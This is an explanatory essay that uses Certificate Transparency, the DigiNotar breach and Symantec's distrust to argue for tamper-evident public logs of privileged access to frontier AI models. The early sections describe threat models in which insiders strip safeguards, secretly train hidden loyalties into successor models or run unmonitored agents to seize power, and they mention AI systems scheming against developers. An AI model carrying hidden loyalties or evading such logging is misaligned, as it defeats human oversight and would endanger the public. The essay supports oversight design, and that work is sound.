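# Certificate Transparency as a model for publicly verifiable logs of frontier-model access

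## Certificates, privileged access to AI models, and the proposal to log it

Certificate Transparency (CT) is a system of public logs that list the certificates issued for websites. A certificate is a signed statement that a particular cryptographic key belongs to a particular site, and browsers rely on one whenever they open a secure page. If a log's operator changes or deletes an old entry, this leaves evidence that others can find. Site owners use the logs to learn whether someone has obtained a certificate in their name.

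Some AI researchers have recently called for records with a similar purpose. They worry that a few people inside an AI company or a government could use the most powerful models to take power illegally, and they want a trustworthy account of who uses those models and for what. CT is a natural design to borrow from because it already lets outsiders check the conduct of companies they have no particular reason to trust.

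### How a browser decides whom to trust

When someone types in a bank's address, the traffic passes through equipment that belongs to strangers, such as the café's router or the internet provider's network. Any of these strangers could answer in the bank's place. Encryption alone does not prevent this, because a browser can set up a properly encrypted connection to an impostor. The browser needs the bank's public key and some evidence that the key really is the bank's.

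A certificate authority (CA) is a company that checks who controls a site and issues its certificate. To get one, a bank generates a pair of matching keys, keeps the private key secret and sends the public key to the CA. The CA tests whether the bank controls the domain name, often by emailing a secret link to an address that only the site's administrator should be able to read. It then signs a certificate that links the domain name to the public key. The bank's server sends this certificate to the browser on every visit. The browser has a built-in list of CAs that its maker trusts, so it can check the CA's signature, check that the name matches the address, and make the server prove that it holds the private key. The browser and server then agree on a temporary key and encrypt everything they exchange.

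In August 2020 Firefox trusted 147 root certificates (a CA's own master certificates) from 52 organisations, and Microsoft Windows trusted 255 from 101. A CA can also use its root certificate to authorise other issuers. As a rule, any of these organisations can sign a certificate for any site, so a bank gains little by choosing a careful CA.

Suppose an attacker controls a router between the bank and its customers, and a CA on the list, other than the one the bank uses, is dishonest or has been hacked. The attacker makes a new key pair and has that CA sign a certificate joining the bank's name to the attacker's public key. When a customer connects, the router presents the false certificate, and the browser accepts it because the signature is valid. The attacker decrypts and reads what the customer types, then passes it on to the real bank over a second connection. The customer sees the right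 address and the usual signs of a secure page, and the bank sees what looks like an ordinary visit.

A CA can wrongly issue a certificate through carelessness as well as dishonesty. In January 2015 a Finnish man registered the user name "hostmaster" at the Finnish version of Microsoft's Live email service. A CA accepted his control of that address as proof that he controlled the domain, and issued him a certificate for live.fi, which he did not own. A CA can revoke such a certificate once it learns of the mistake, but somebody has to notice first, and before CT site owners had no public list of certificates to check.

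### Hashes and signatures

Transparency logs depend on two tools, one of which is the hash function. It turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length (256 bits for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same hash, changing even a comma gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files that share a hash. Someone who keeps only the 32-byte hash can therefore check years later whether a huge archive has changed. Logs also hash the hashes, in a structure called a Merkle tree, so that one short value covers every entry. This check works only for people who received the hash before the archive was changed. If the archive's keeper holds the only copy of the hash, he can rewrite the archive and compute a new hash.

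The other tool is the digital signature. A signer produces one from a message and a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. Changing the message makes the signature invalid, and forging a signature requires the private key. A signature is therefore good evidence against the signer, because a third party can verify it independently. It is not evidence that the signed statement is true. The false certificate in the example above, for instance, has a valid signature. A signer can also sign contradictory statements for different readers.

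### What counts as privileged access

Ordinary customers of an AI company get a model that the company has released and trained to refuse certain requests, and they can use it as much as their budget and the company's limits allow. Privileged access gives a user powers that these customers lack, and it comes in at least three forms.

Insiders may have access to models that nobody outside can use. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes one that made headlines for its mathematics in May 2026 while still unreleased, and that OpenAI later pulled back over safety concerns. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip* relays, in Turkish, an Axios report in which unnamed sources say both companies' internal systems are far ahead of their public ones. The same sources say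 people inside the companies have discussed keeping the most advanced future models for internal use only, which would make a head start of some months permanent.

Insiders may also have access to a model without safeguards, since researchers who test what a model can do often use a "helpful-only" version that lacks the guardrails of the public release. Transformer raises the possibility that a malicious employee could strip a model's safety filters and have it organise a large cyberattack.

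Privileged access also allows use at a larger scale. A customer can run many AI agents (copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own), but usage limits or cost will eventually restrict how many. Whoever allocates the company's own computers is not restricted in the same way, and could set tens of thousands of agents to work on one private project. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power devoted to writing internal AI code rose a hundredfold in six months.

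Privileged use can also be defined by the work done. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) defines internally deployed models by their "privileged tasks", the tasks that materially shape a developer's research, development or operational infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating models. This definition includes the work of an engineer who maintains the company's servers with the public model, but not that of a chief executive who uses special access to an unreleased model to get advice on winning over a legislature. For anyone worried about seizures of power, the executive's session is the one to record.

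### The fear of a seizure of power

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out that worry at length in *AI-Enabled Coups*, which the research organisation Forethought published in April 2025. They argue that even a dictator depends on soldiers, officials and workers, whose reluctance to follow illegal orders has been a crucial check on power. AI would make their consent unnecessary if it surpassed top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning and cyber offence, and could also do the jobs of soldiers and civil servants. Leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials would be best placed to exploit this, and they think such a coup could happen in established democracies too.

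"AI-Enabled Coups" identifies three risk factors. First, institutions might replace their staff with AI systems that are openly loyal to a single leader. A president might insist that military robots follow the commander-in-chief, and the developer might train them to obey both the law and the president without settling which comes first. Second, AI systems might have secret loyalties. A chief executive could instruct the company's internal AI to build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to their successors, and an army might eventually buy one of them. Third, a few people might keep the strongest capabilities to themselves. The authors expect that executives could demand unrestricted and unmonitored access by citing productivity or legal liability, and that heads of state could do so by citing national security.

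A log of privileged access would help most with exclusive access, which it would record directly. A secret loyalty might show up indirectly, if the log covered the sessions in which somebody used an internal model to alter the training of its successor. An army that openly obeys one man is a problem for law and procurement, and can be discovered without a log.

Forethought also gives a reason to expect fewer human witnesses over time. Many researchers now need powerful models to do their work, so many people know what a company's best system can do. If AI takes over the research, access could shrink to a handful of senior leaders, leaving few employees who could blow the whistle.

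The likelihood of any of this is still disputed. The authors call the risk "alarmingly high", but all three factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed at the time of writing, and the authors acknowledge "broad disagreement" about whether and when AI will surpass human experts.

### From private logs to public ones

Forethought proposes that companies log internal use of their models and review the logs for signs that someone has tried to get around security or insert a secret loyalty. Companies need logs partly because a single session may not reveal misuse. Lobbying is legal, and people look for software flaws to fix them as well as to exploit them. Reviewers therefore need to look at patterns over many sessions, together with the user's role and duties. Forethought also recommends that models without guardrails be available only through an interface that records their use,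 or only with several people's permission. It wants these controls to work against even the most senior insiders.

They also want outsiders to know who is using AI systems, for what, and with how much computing power. For high-stakes uses, trusted outsiders would get the information and the public would get a redacted version. The trusted group would include executive officials, legislators from all major parties and independent auditors, who would check that the redactions were appropriate. The authors admit that the measures have drawbacks, including lost productivity and the risk that a court will subpoena the logs, and that a powerful leader might abolish them. They reply that many people who would seize power are opportunists, and that other powerful actors would resist losing information they were used to receiving.

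The report does not ask that the logs themselves be tamper-proof. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) make that demand in *AI Integrity*, which is about protecting AI systems from secret modification. They call for "tamper-proof logging" of the infrastructure that companies use to build and deploy models, and for "tamper-proof audit logs documenting all changes" to the algorithms that filter training data. They also want a record of who approved each deployment and what tests came before it. For storing training data, they mention write-once drives and blockchain-based systems. These proposals do not cover everyday use of the finished model, but their account of insiders applies there too. They write that senior leaders can often override security controls, pass off unusual access as a business need, and influence the internal review.

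Other papers focus on wide coverage and give less attention to tampering. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that developers report how they monitor internal access and "whether all interactions are logged". *AI companies’ unmonitored internal AI use poses serious risks* recommends, as a minimum, "logging all internal use of frontier models" and analyzing the logs, although it addresses the risk of an AI system scheming against its developer rather than a human plotter. A public, tamper-evident log of all privileged use would combine the demands for wide coverage and for protection against tampering. That combination is an inference from CT; neither Forethought nor Banerjee and Aarne propose it.

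"Tamper-evident" is the more accurate term for what CT could contribute. A write-once drive is meant to prevent alteration, but the company owns the drive and can replace it. A public log doesn't stop the company from altering its own files, but it lets other people detect the change.

Suppose a company's chief executive spends an evening running 20,000 agents on a model without safeguards. The company's private record holds the executive's name, the model, the computing power, the stated purpose and the full transcript. The company publishes only the date, a broad category such as "safeguards off", and a hash of the record. The record should include a long random number so that outsiders can't guess its contents and test their guesses against the hash. Six months later, a legislative committee asks for the record, hashes what it receives and compares the result with the published hash. The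 two will differ if anyone has edited the record, and if anyone has deleted it, the company will have no document that matches the published hash. The public learns no trade secrets, but it knows that the session took place and can see if the company stops publishing.

Private records do not offer this, even when outsiders can inspect them. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI has agreed to let four evaluators work with some of its internal resources, including monitoring systems. But evaluators see what the company's own systems have kept, and they work under contracts. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that in early October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI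 denied wanting approval over whole reports.

The committee in the example can check only sessions for which the company published something. If the executive had ordered the staff to leave the evening out of the log, there would be no hash to show the committee that a document was missing. If a CA hides a certificate, browsers can reject it because no log has acknowledged it. But the company's own computers will run the model without a log entry unless someone has built them to require one.

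## DigiNotar and how certificate logs work

### The break-in of 2011

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority (CA) with about 50 employees. It began in 1998 as a joint venture of notaries, and by 2011 Dutch public bodies relied on its certificates to identify citizens online and to register vehicles and property. Browsers worldwide also trusted its certificates.

On 17 June 2011 an intruder got into DigiNotar's public web servers. The machines that signed certificates had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder tunnelled to them through other company computers and reached them on 1 July. The intruder first tried to make a false certificate on 2 July and first succeeded on 10 July. This chronology comes from *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), the final report of Fox-IT, a Dutch security firm that investigated first for DigiNotar and then for the Dutch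 interior ministry. Fox-IT found that the intruder had taken over all eight servers that managed certificates. Prins (2011) had already reported in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach “Operation Black Tulip”* that the servers belonged to a single Windows domain, so one user name and password opened them all, and that the password was weak.

The intruder also needed DigiNotar's private keys, which were stored in a separate hardware device. To activate a key, an employee had to insert a smartcard and type a PIN. DigiNotar could not produce records of when its staff had used the cards. Some keys must have been active, though, because several servers were automatically signing routine lists of revoked certificates, which requires an active key.

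DigiNotar noticed the problem on 19 July, when its staff repaired an automatic test that had stopped working. The test compared the certificates its servers had issued with the company's administrative records, and the two did not match. Staff revoked 128 false certificates at once, 129 more two days later, and another 75 on 27 July. By the end of the month they thought they had contained the problem. DigiNotar did not promptly tell its customers or the government. *Operation Black Tulip*, a comment by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lists this first among three failings.

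They had missed at least one certificate. The intruder had made it on 10 July for *.google.com, which covers Gmail and Google's other services under that domain, and Prins found no trace of its serial number in the CA system's records. From 4 August somebody used it on a large scale against people in Iran. Hoogstraaten and colleagues think the attacker probably flooded Iranian name servers, which translate site names into network addresses, with false answers. People who typed Google's address then reached the attacker's machine, and the false certificate let him read their email and take the cookies that kept them signed in. With control of a mailbox, he could also reset passwords on Facebook or Twitter.

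When a browser receives a certificate, it can check with the issuing CA whether the certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server logged these checks. Requests about the false Google certificate came from 298,140 different internet addresses. About 95% of the requests came from Iran, and most of the rest seem to have passed through privacy services such as Tor. The number of people affected is uncertain, since a household can share one address, one person can use several, and some older browsers never made these checks. The investigators also found traces that pointed to an intruder in Iran.

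On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user wrote on a Google support forum that Chrome was refusing to open the site. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next evening. On 3 September the Dutch government withdrew its trust in DigiNotar and took over its operations, and the browser makers that still trusted the company dropped it. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day.

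### What outsiders could not see

For 49 days, from 10 July to 28 August, Google had no way to find out that someone else held a valid certificate in its name. It had never dealt with DigiNotar about that certificate, and its servers received nothing that would have revealed it.

The attack was discovered because Chrome checked certificates for Google's own sites against a short built-in list of permitted CAs. Fox-IT counted 531 false certificates and said that its list was incomplete. They included certificates for Facebook, Twitter, Skype, Microsoft's update service, the CIA, Mossad and the British Secret Intelligence Service. Chrome's check would not have caught any of these, because it covered only Google's sites.

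Checking a certificate with the CA did not help either, because DigiNotar's server returned "good" for any serial number not on its list of revoked certificates, including numbers it had no record of. This was standard behaviour at the time. Besides requests about the Google certificate, the server received requests about eight serial numbers for which the investigators never found a certificate, and it returned "good" for all eight. These requests may have come from smaller attacks or from the attacker's own tests, but nobody has established their source.

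Even with access to DigiNotar's systems, nobody could draw up a reliable list of what the company had signed. The signing software kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the investigators found signs of tampering. Suspicious entries could still be useful evidence, but as Hoogstraaten and colleagues pointed out, their absence could not show that nothing had happened. The software may also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. All of DigiNotar's certificates therefore became suspect, and at the end of September its government certificates had to be revoked, including the genuine ones.

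A private log of privileged access to AI models could fail in the same way, though this is an inference from the DigiNotar case. If a senior insider can administer the machines that store the record of who used an unreleased model, an investigator who finds no trace of misuse has learned very little. The investigator would also have trouble clearing innocent people.

### A log whose keeper may be dishonest

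Much of the remedy already existed two years before the break-in, when *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) studied logs whose keeper cannot be trusted. Clients send events to the keeper, and auditors challenge it to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the log is consistent with the version they saw before. Commercial products relied on write-only hardware, and Crosby and Wallach objected that these products are secure only if the hardware works correctly.

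Crosby and Wallach assumed that the log's keeper might become dishonest at some unknown time, and they wanted any tampering with earlier records to be detectable. They built their log on the hash tree, which Ralph Merkle had devised in the late 1970s for digital signatures, because it lets an auditor check a very large log using only a few hashes. Earlier cryptographic methods had been too slow, but their prototype accepted more than 1,750 events a second and answered more than 8,000 audits a second.

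Three engineers at Google used a closely related structure to build a system for certificates. *Certificate Transparency* (Laurie, Langley and Kasper, 2013) sets out the protocol. It was published with the status "experimental" as RFC 6962, part of the numbered series in which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) publishes the internet's technical protocols. The paper proposes that CAs log every certificate they issue, and that browsers eventually refuse unlogged ones. It describes the logs as "untrusted", because the design lets outsiders catch an operator who cheats.

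A log operator accepts certificates from anyone, but it must check that a chain of signatures connects each one to a CA on the log's published list. Otherwise, anyone could flood the log with junk. The operator stores the whole chain so that a CA can't later deny what it signed. The operator may not put conditions on reading the log or sharing its contents.

A monitor downloads every new entry. A bank might run one, or pay someone to, so that the bank is alerted when a certificate it did not order appears for its name. The monitor also checks the operator by rebuilding the tree from the entries and comparing the result with the hash that the operator signed. An auditor makes smaller checks. It holds only partial information about the log, such as two tree heads from different days, and asks the operator to prove that they are consistent. An auditor can be a separate service or software inside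 a monitor or a browser.

In December 2021 the IETF published a second version of the design, RFC 9162, *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, 2021). It formally replaced the first version, RFC 6962, but has not done so in practice. According to a write-up at the IETF, the working group gave it only experimental status because nobody had deployed it and there was too little experience with running it. In *Certificate Transparency versions and status of CTv2*, a discussion on the forum of the non-profit CA Let's Encrypt, one participant wrote that nobody ran logs of the second version and that Let's Encrypt had no plans to. A forum post is weak evidence by itself, but it is consistent with Google Chrome's *Certificate Transparency*, which states that the company tests new logs against RFC 6962 or static-ct-api, a newer way of serving the same kind of log, and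 not against the second version. RFC 6962, published in 2013, therefore remains the better guide to the logs that browsers use today.

### One certificate from request to log

Suppose a bank asks its CA for a certificate. The CA checks that the bank controls the domain name. It wants to include a receipt from a log in the certificate, but the log operator can't give a receipt for a certificate that doesn't exist yet.

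The CA solves this with a precertificate, which has the same contents as the planned certificate plus a marker, called a poison extension, that makes every browser reject it. The CA signs the precertificate and sends it to one or more logs. Under RFC 6962, the signature is a binding statement of intent to issue the certificate, so issuing a wrong precertificate is as serious as issuing a wrong certificate.

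The operator checks the chain of signatures and immediately returns a signed certificate timestamp (SCT). An SCT contains the identity of the log, the time in milliseconds, and a signature over the time and the contents of the certificate. It is the operator's signed promise to put the certificate into the log within a fixed period, the maximum merge delay. The CA copies the SCTs into the certificate, removes the poison, signs the result and delivers it. By five past ten the bank can install it. (A site can also send SCTs separately when a browser connects, but putting them in the certificate means that the bank's server needs no new software.)

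When a customer visits, the browser checks the certificate as it always did, then checks the SCT's signature with the log's public key. It does not have to contact the log, so a slow or broken log doesn't delay the page.

To keep its promise, the operator must periodically add all its new entries to the tree and sign a new tree head, which consists of the time, the number of entries and the top hash. If no new entries arrive, it must still sign the old hash again with a fresh time, so that others can tell the log is still running. A monitor that sees the new tree head fetches the new entries, finds the bank's name, and tells the bank.

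The delay lets an operator spread a log over many servers without holding up the CA, according to the project's site, Certificate Transparency. Evertrust, a company that sells certificate software, puts the typical delay at 24 hours, so the bank's certificate might be in use from 10:05 on Monday but not appear in the log until 10:05 on Tuesday. Newer logs are much faster. In *Upcoming policy and log list schema changes to support static-ct-api logs*, the Chrome team said it would consider static logs only if their maximum merge delay was ten seconds or less. Luke Valenta then asked whether the figure should be zero, in the thread DeBlasio (2025) had opened with *Chrome CT Policy changes to accept static-ct-api logs*. An SCT from a static log includes the entry's position, so the operator can hardly issue one before giving the entry a place in the log.

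A log operator can sign an SCT and then leave the certificate out of the log, through a fault or on purpose. Anyone who holds the SCT can check by asking for an inclusion proof once the merge delay has passed. If the operator can't supply one, the SCT and a later tree head, both signed by the operator, are together evidence against it.

If such a system had existed in 2011 and browsers had refused certificates without an SCT, the intruder could still have made the false Google certificate and, because DigiNotar's signature was valid, had it logged. But by 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began, it would have appeared in a public log that he did not control. Google would still have had to watch the log and spot the certificate, since logs don't recognise false certificates and RFC 6962 leaves that to the site's owner. DigiNotar would then have had to revoke it when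 asked.

The merge delay matters more if the log is to cover the use of AI models, though this is again an inference from the design. A 24-hour delay is short compared with the weeks for which an attacker hopes to use a certificate, but the chief executive who runs 20,000 agents for an evening would be finished before it ended. A log of model access would need either something like the ten-second limit or a rule that a session can't begin until its entry is in the tree.

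### How the tree is built

The top hash of the tree has to change if anyone alters, removes or reorders an entry, and it has to allow short proofs. A single hash of the whole log would meet the first requirement, but checking one certificate would then require downloading all the others.

A Merkle tree works in layers. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, until one hash is left. RFC 6962 has two formulas, one for the hash of an entry (a leaf) and one for the hash of a pair (a node):

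```
leaf hash = SHA-256(0x00 || entry)
node hash = SHA-256(0x01 || left hash || right hash)
```

The sign || joins two strings end to end, and 0x00 and 0x01 are single bytes with the values zero and one. The different first bytes ensure that no leaf can pass for a node. Without them, someone could present the 64 bytes formed by two neighbouring hashes as an entry, and it would have the same hash as the real node above the pair.

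Here is a log of eight entries, numbered 0 to 7. H[5] stands for the hash of entry 5, and H[4–7] for the hash that covers entries 4 to 7.

```
                     H[0–7]
                  /          \
           H[0–3]              H[4–7]
           /    \              /    \
      H[0–1]   H[2–3]     H[4–5]   H[6–7]
       /  \     /  \       /  \     /  \
      0    1   2    3     4    5   6    7
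```

Changing one letter in entry 2 changes H[2], and with it H[2–3], H[0–3] and the top hash H[0–7]. The other hashes stay the same.

Most logs don't have an exact power of two entries. In those logs, the left branch takes the largest power of two smaller than the total, the right branch takes the rest, and each branch is split by the same rule. When this log had six entries, the left branch held entries 0 to 3 and the right branch held 4 and 5, so its top hash was the hash of H[0–3] and H[4–5]. Because the rule allows only one arrangement, two people who have the same entries in the same order will always compute the same top hash. The rule also means that a full branch never changes, so H[0–3] is the same in the log of six entries as in the log of eight, and would be the same in a log of a billion.

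### Proving that an entry is in the log

Suppose the bank's certificate is entry 5. An auditor has the certificate and a signed tree head for eight entries, and nothing else. The operator gives it the entry's position and three hashes: H[4], H[6–7] and H[0–3]. These are the neighbours that the auditor lacks on the way from entry 5 to the top. The auditor does the rest itself:

```
H[5]   = SHA-256(0x00 || entry 5)
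H[4–5] = SHA-256(0x01 || H[4]   || H[5])
H[4–7] = SHA-256(0x01 || H[4–5] || H[6–7])
H[0–7] = SHA-256(0x01 || H[0–3] || H[4–7])
```

If the last line equals the hash in the signed tree head, the certificate is in the log. The entry's position determines which hash goes on the left in each step. Entry 5 is the right-hand member of its pair, so H[4] goes first, but pair 4–5 is to the left of pair 6–7, so H[6–7] goes second.

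The operator can't fake this proof for a certificate that is not in the tree. It would have to find neighbour hashes that combine with that certificate's hash to give the correct top hash, which would require two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

The three hashes take 96 bytes. Each doubling of the log adds one layer, which adds one hash to the proof, so a proof takes about 32 bytes times the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries. That is 20 hashes (640 bytes) for a million entries and 30 hashes (960 bytes) for a billion. A plain list of a billion hashes would take 32 gigabytes.

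An inclusion proof shows only that this exact entry is at this position in the tree whose top hash the operator signed. It doesn't show that the certificate was properly issued, and a fraudulent certificate for google.com would pass as easily as a genuine one. Nor does it show that any monitor has read the entry. The operator sets the time on the tree head, so outsiders can rely on it only if one of them received the tree head at about that time and kept it.

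An inclusion proof also can't show that an entry is absent from the log. The log lists certificates in order of arrival, so a bank's certificates can be anywhere in it, and no short list of hashes can show that the bank has no second certificate there. Someone has to read the whole log, which is why RFC 6962 expects a monitor to look at every new entry. This is a serious burden when the log is large, whereas an auditor needs only a kilobyte.

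A log of model access that used the same mechanism would have the same limits. If a committee asked an AI company for the record of a certain evening, it would need only a few hundred bytes of hashes to check that the record was included under a tree head that outsiders already hold. But an inclusion proof can't show whether there was another session that night. To find any others that the company published, the committee would have to go through the whole log, and it still wouldn't find sessions that the company left out.

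### Proving that the log has only grown

An inclusion proof shows only that a certificate is in the tree with a particular tree head. An operator could include a certificate in Monday's tree and publish a tree without it on Tuesday. Every inclusion proof from Tuesday's tree would still check out, so somebody has to compare the two trees to catch the removal.

Say the auditor kept the tree head from when the log had six entries and now receives one for eight. The operator must show that the first six entries of the new log are the same as the old six, in the same order. It sends three hashes: H[0–3], H[4–5] and H[6–7]. With the first two the auditor rebuilds the old top hash:

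```
H[0–5] = SHA-256(0x01 || H[0–3] || H[4–5])
```

It then uses the same two hashes, together with the third, to rebuild the new one:

```
H[4–7] = SHA-256(0x01 || H[4–5] || H[6–7])
H[0–7] = SHA-256(0x01 || H[0–3] || H[4–7])
```

Both results must match the signed tree heads. Only H[6–7] covers new entries. The other two hashes cover the old entries, and the auditor has used the same values for them in both trees.

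If the operator secretly replaced entry 2 between the two dates, the new tree would have a different hash for entries 0 to 3. The proof includes only one value for this hash, and no value can produce both the old and new top hashes. The original H[0–3] produces only the old one, and the changed value produces only the new one. The auditor would also detect the change if the operator deleted entry 2 and moved the later entries up, because that changes the same hash.

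Consistency proofs are about as short as inclusion proofs. RFC 6962 puts the maximum at one hash more than the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, so a log of a billion entries needs at most 31 hashes. Between checks, an auditor needs to keep only the last tree head it accepted.

The proof shows that the larger tree begins with the smaller one, unchanged. It does not show that the entries are true or that the two added since the last check belong there. It also does not reveal the contents of the entries, because the auditor receives only hashes. An operator might sign a tree head and then refuse to hand over the entries beneath it. Under RFC 6962, monitors should treat entries that stay unavailable for an extended period as misbehaviour, but a refusal is harder to prove to others than a deletion because it leaves no contradictory signatures.

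The comparison also covers only the tree heads that the auditor has. An operator could keep two versions of the log, each growing properly, and show one to the bank and the other to the bank's customers. Neither group would find anything wrong until somebody compared a tree head from each version, so Laurie, Langley and Kasper wanted everyone who uses a log to exchange the tree heads they receive.

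In a log of AI model access, a consistency proof would guard against a company covering up a session by deleting or altering an entry it had already published. Once a single outsider holds a tree head that includes the entry, the company can't do either and still give that outsider a valid proof. It could only stop answering, which the outsider would also notice. The proof does nothing about a session that the company never logged.

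## Symantec and the browsers that refuse unlogged certificates

When Laurie and colleagues published their design in 2013, no CA had to log its certificates. Browser makers pressured CAs to do so by making their browsers reject certificates that lack SCTs. Google first imposed this penalty on one company, Symantec, which owned one of the oldest and largest CAs.

### The test certificates of 2015

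Google started with a milder rule. From 1 January 2015 it required CAs to log Extended Validation (EV) certificates, for which the CA also checks the legal identity of the organisation behind the site. Browsers showed that organisation's name in the address bar. If an EV certificate was not in the logs, Chrome left the name out but still opened the page without a warning, according to an older version of Chromium's documentation. (Chromium is the open-source project behind Chrome.)

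In mid-September 2015 Google learned that Thawte, one of Symantec's CAs, had signed an EV precertificate for google.com that Google had not requested. SecurityWeek reported that it was discovered through the logs. Symantec said it was a test, and disclosed 23 test certificates that it had issued to five organisations, including Google and the browser maker Opera, without the domain owners' knowledge.

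That count was too low. Sleevi wrote in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2015) that Google had found several more "using only the Certificate Transparency logs and a few minutes of work". Google passed them to other browser makers on 6 October. Six days later Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had ever registered.

*CA/Symantec Issues*, a list by Firefox's maker, Mozilla, that Symantec checked for accuracy, dates the practice to April 2009. Quality-assurance staff could order certificates through old tools without any review. Industry rules allowed tests on unregistered domains until April 2014, but Symantec continued them after that. Symantec claimed that its tool had never exposed the private keys to employees, and Google demanded that an outside auditor check this. Mozilla later wrote that Symantec's staff would have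 had access to the keys. An employee with such a key and control of someone's connection could have impersonated Google to that person.

Symantec found most of these 2,645 certificates through its own searches, because in 2015 only EV certificates had to be logged. Google learned from the log entries that Symantec's first search had missed some, which it could not have learned from Symantec's statements alone. Sleevi argued that wider logging would have given far more insight into the problem and might have revealed it sooner. Google therefore required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, and Chrome would reject any new one that did not comply.

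### The partners' certificates of 2017

On 19 January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, posted a new set of suspicious Symantec certificates on a public Mozilla forum. A report in Mozilla's bug tracker linked to copies on crt.sh, a public search site for the logs. Some contained plainly made-up details, such as an organisation called "12" in a city called "1".

The certificates came from CrossCert, a Korean company that was one of four outside companies Symantec let issue certificates under its name. Those certificates did not show which company had issued them. CrossCert employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and nobody at Symantec reviewed the overrides. Symantec relied on outside audits to supervise its partners, but CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017.

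In March 2017 Google wrote that an initial 127 certificates had grown to "at least 30,000". The larger figure can overstate the problem, because Mozilla's breakdown suggests that it covers every certificate the four partners had issued, more than 10,000 from CrossCert and more than 20,000 from the others. Mozilla counted only 127 confirmed errors, all by CrossCert. For the other three partners, Symantec looked for faulty checks in the partners' own records, which Mozilla thought might be unreliable. The DigiNotar investigators had faced much the same difficulty.

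Neither Google nor Mozilla claimed that anyone had used these certificates to impersonate a site. One critic on Google's forum wrote that no Symantec certificate was ever likely to harm anyone, and that Google was punishing honest site owners over procedure. Google based its case on Symantec's conduct, which included letting at least four parties issue certificates without proper supervision, keeping quiet about problems it knew of, and answering questions only as Google asked them. The critic may have been right about the harm, but a browser can't distinguish a carefully checked certificate from a carelessly checked one.

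### Withdrawing trust in stages

Browser makers had dropped DigiNotar within a week of the first public report, but Symantec was too big to drop that quickly. It had issued more than 30% of the certificates valid in January 2015. Its certificates also accounted for 42% of the checks that Firefox made, though Google noted that this figure overstated the likely disruption because it gave more weight to busy sites. Google worried that frequent errors would teach people to ignore security warnings. It also expected users to blame the browser if only one browser refused a certificate.

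Google first proposed that Chrome reduce the maximum lifetime it accepted for Symantec certificates, in steps, from 33 months to nine. Developers complained that they couldn't work out when their sites would break. By the end of July 2017 Google had settled on a simpler timetable, set out in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Symantec would have had to hand over issuance to an independent operator while it rebuilt its systems, but it sold the business to another CA, DigiCert, instead.

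Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* describes how Chrome carried out the plan. Chrome 65 stopped trusting certificates that the old Symantec systems issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66, due in April 2018, rejected those issued before 1 June 2016, which Chromium called the most at-risk. Symantec had to log every certificate it issued from that date, so the public had no complete list of the older ones. Chrome 70 rejected the rest in October 2018, first for a small share of users and then for everyone over several weeks.

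Site owners were slow to replace their Symantec certificates. In December 2017 the security company Rapid7 (2017) scanned the internet and found nearly 525,000 certificates that the first cut-off would affect. In March 2018, *Distrust of Symantec TLS Certificates* (Thayer, 2018) reported that about 1% of the million most popular sites still used certificates that Firefox 60 would reject in May. In mid-2018 Mozilla found that the final cut-off would still affect 3.5% of the top million sites. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Mozilla Delay Distrust with Continued Symantec Certificate Use*, Mozilla postponed that step in Firefox because the figure was still "well over" 1%, although DigiCert was offering free replacements. The Media Trust's *Mozilla delays distrust of Symantec TLS certificates, Google doesn't* reported that the date moved from 23 October to December at the earliest.

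### How logging became compulsory

Google extended the logging requirement to every publicly trusted CA for certificates issued after 30 April 2018. Apple did the same for certificates issued after 15 October 2018, and Mozilla began enforcing the requirement in desktop Firefox in February 2025. If a site's certificate lacks the necessary SCTs, Chrome shows a full-page warning instead of the site. Chromium's current documentation advises site owners whose CA does not support logging to look for another.

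Treitz (2026) reports in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* that Chrome, Safari and Firefox each require two SCTs for a certificate valid for up to 180 days and three for a longer one. Few certificates now need three, because industry rules have limited new ones to 200 days since 15 March 2026. The SCTs must come from at least two different log operators, so a CA can't hide a certificate with the help of just one. Until April 2022, Google also required one SCT to come from its own logs. Treitz found that no browser requests an inclusion proof when it opens a page.

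No law requires a CA to log its certificates, and Google did not treat an unlogged certificate as misconduct. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* states that certificates without the required SCTs "will simply fail to validate". Until June 2026, DigiCert let customers keep certificates out of the logs, for instance to hide the domain names of their internal networks, but warned them that browsers would not trust those certificates. The US government's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Requirements* told agencies how to meet Google's rule. Like other site owners, agencies had to comply if they wanted visitors using Chrome to open their sites normally.

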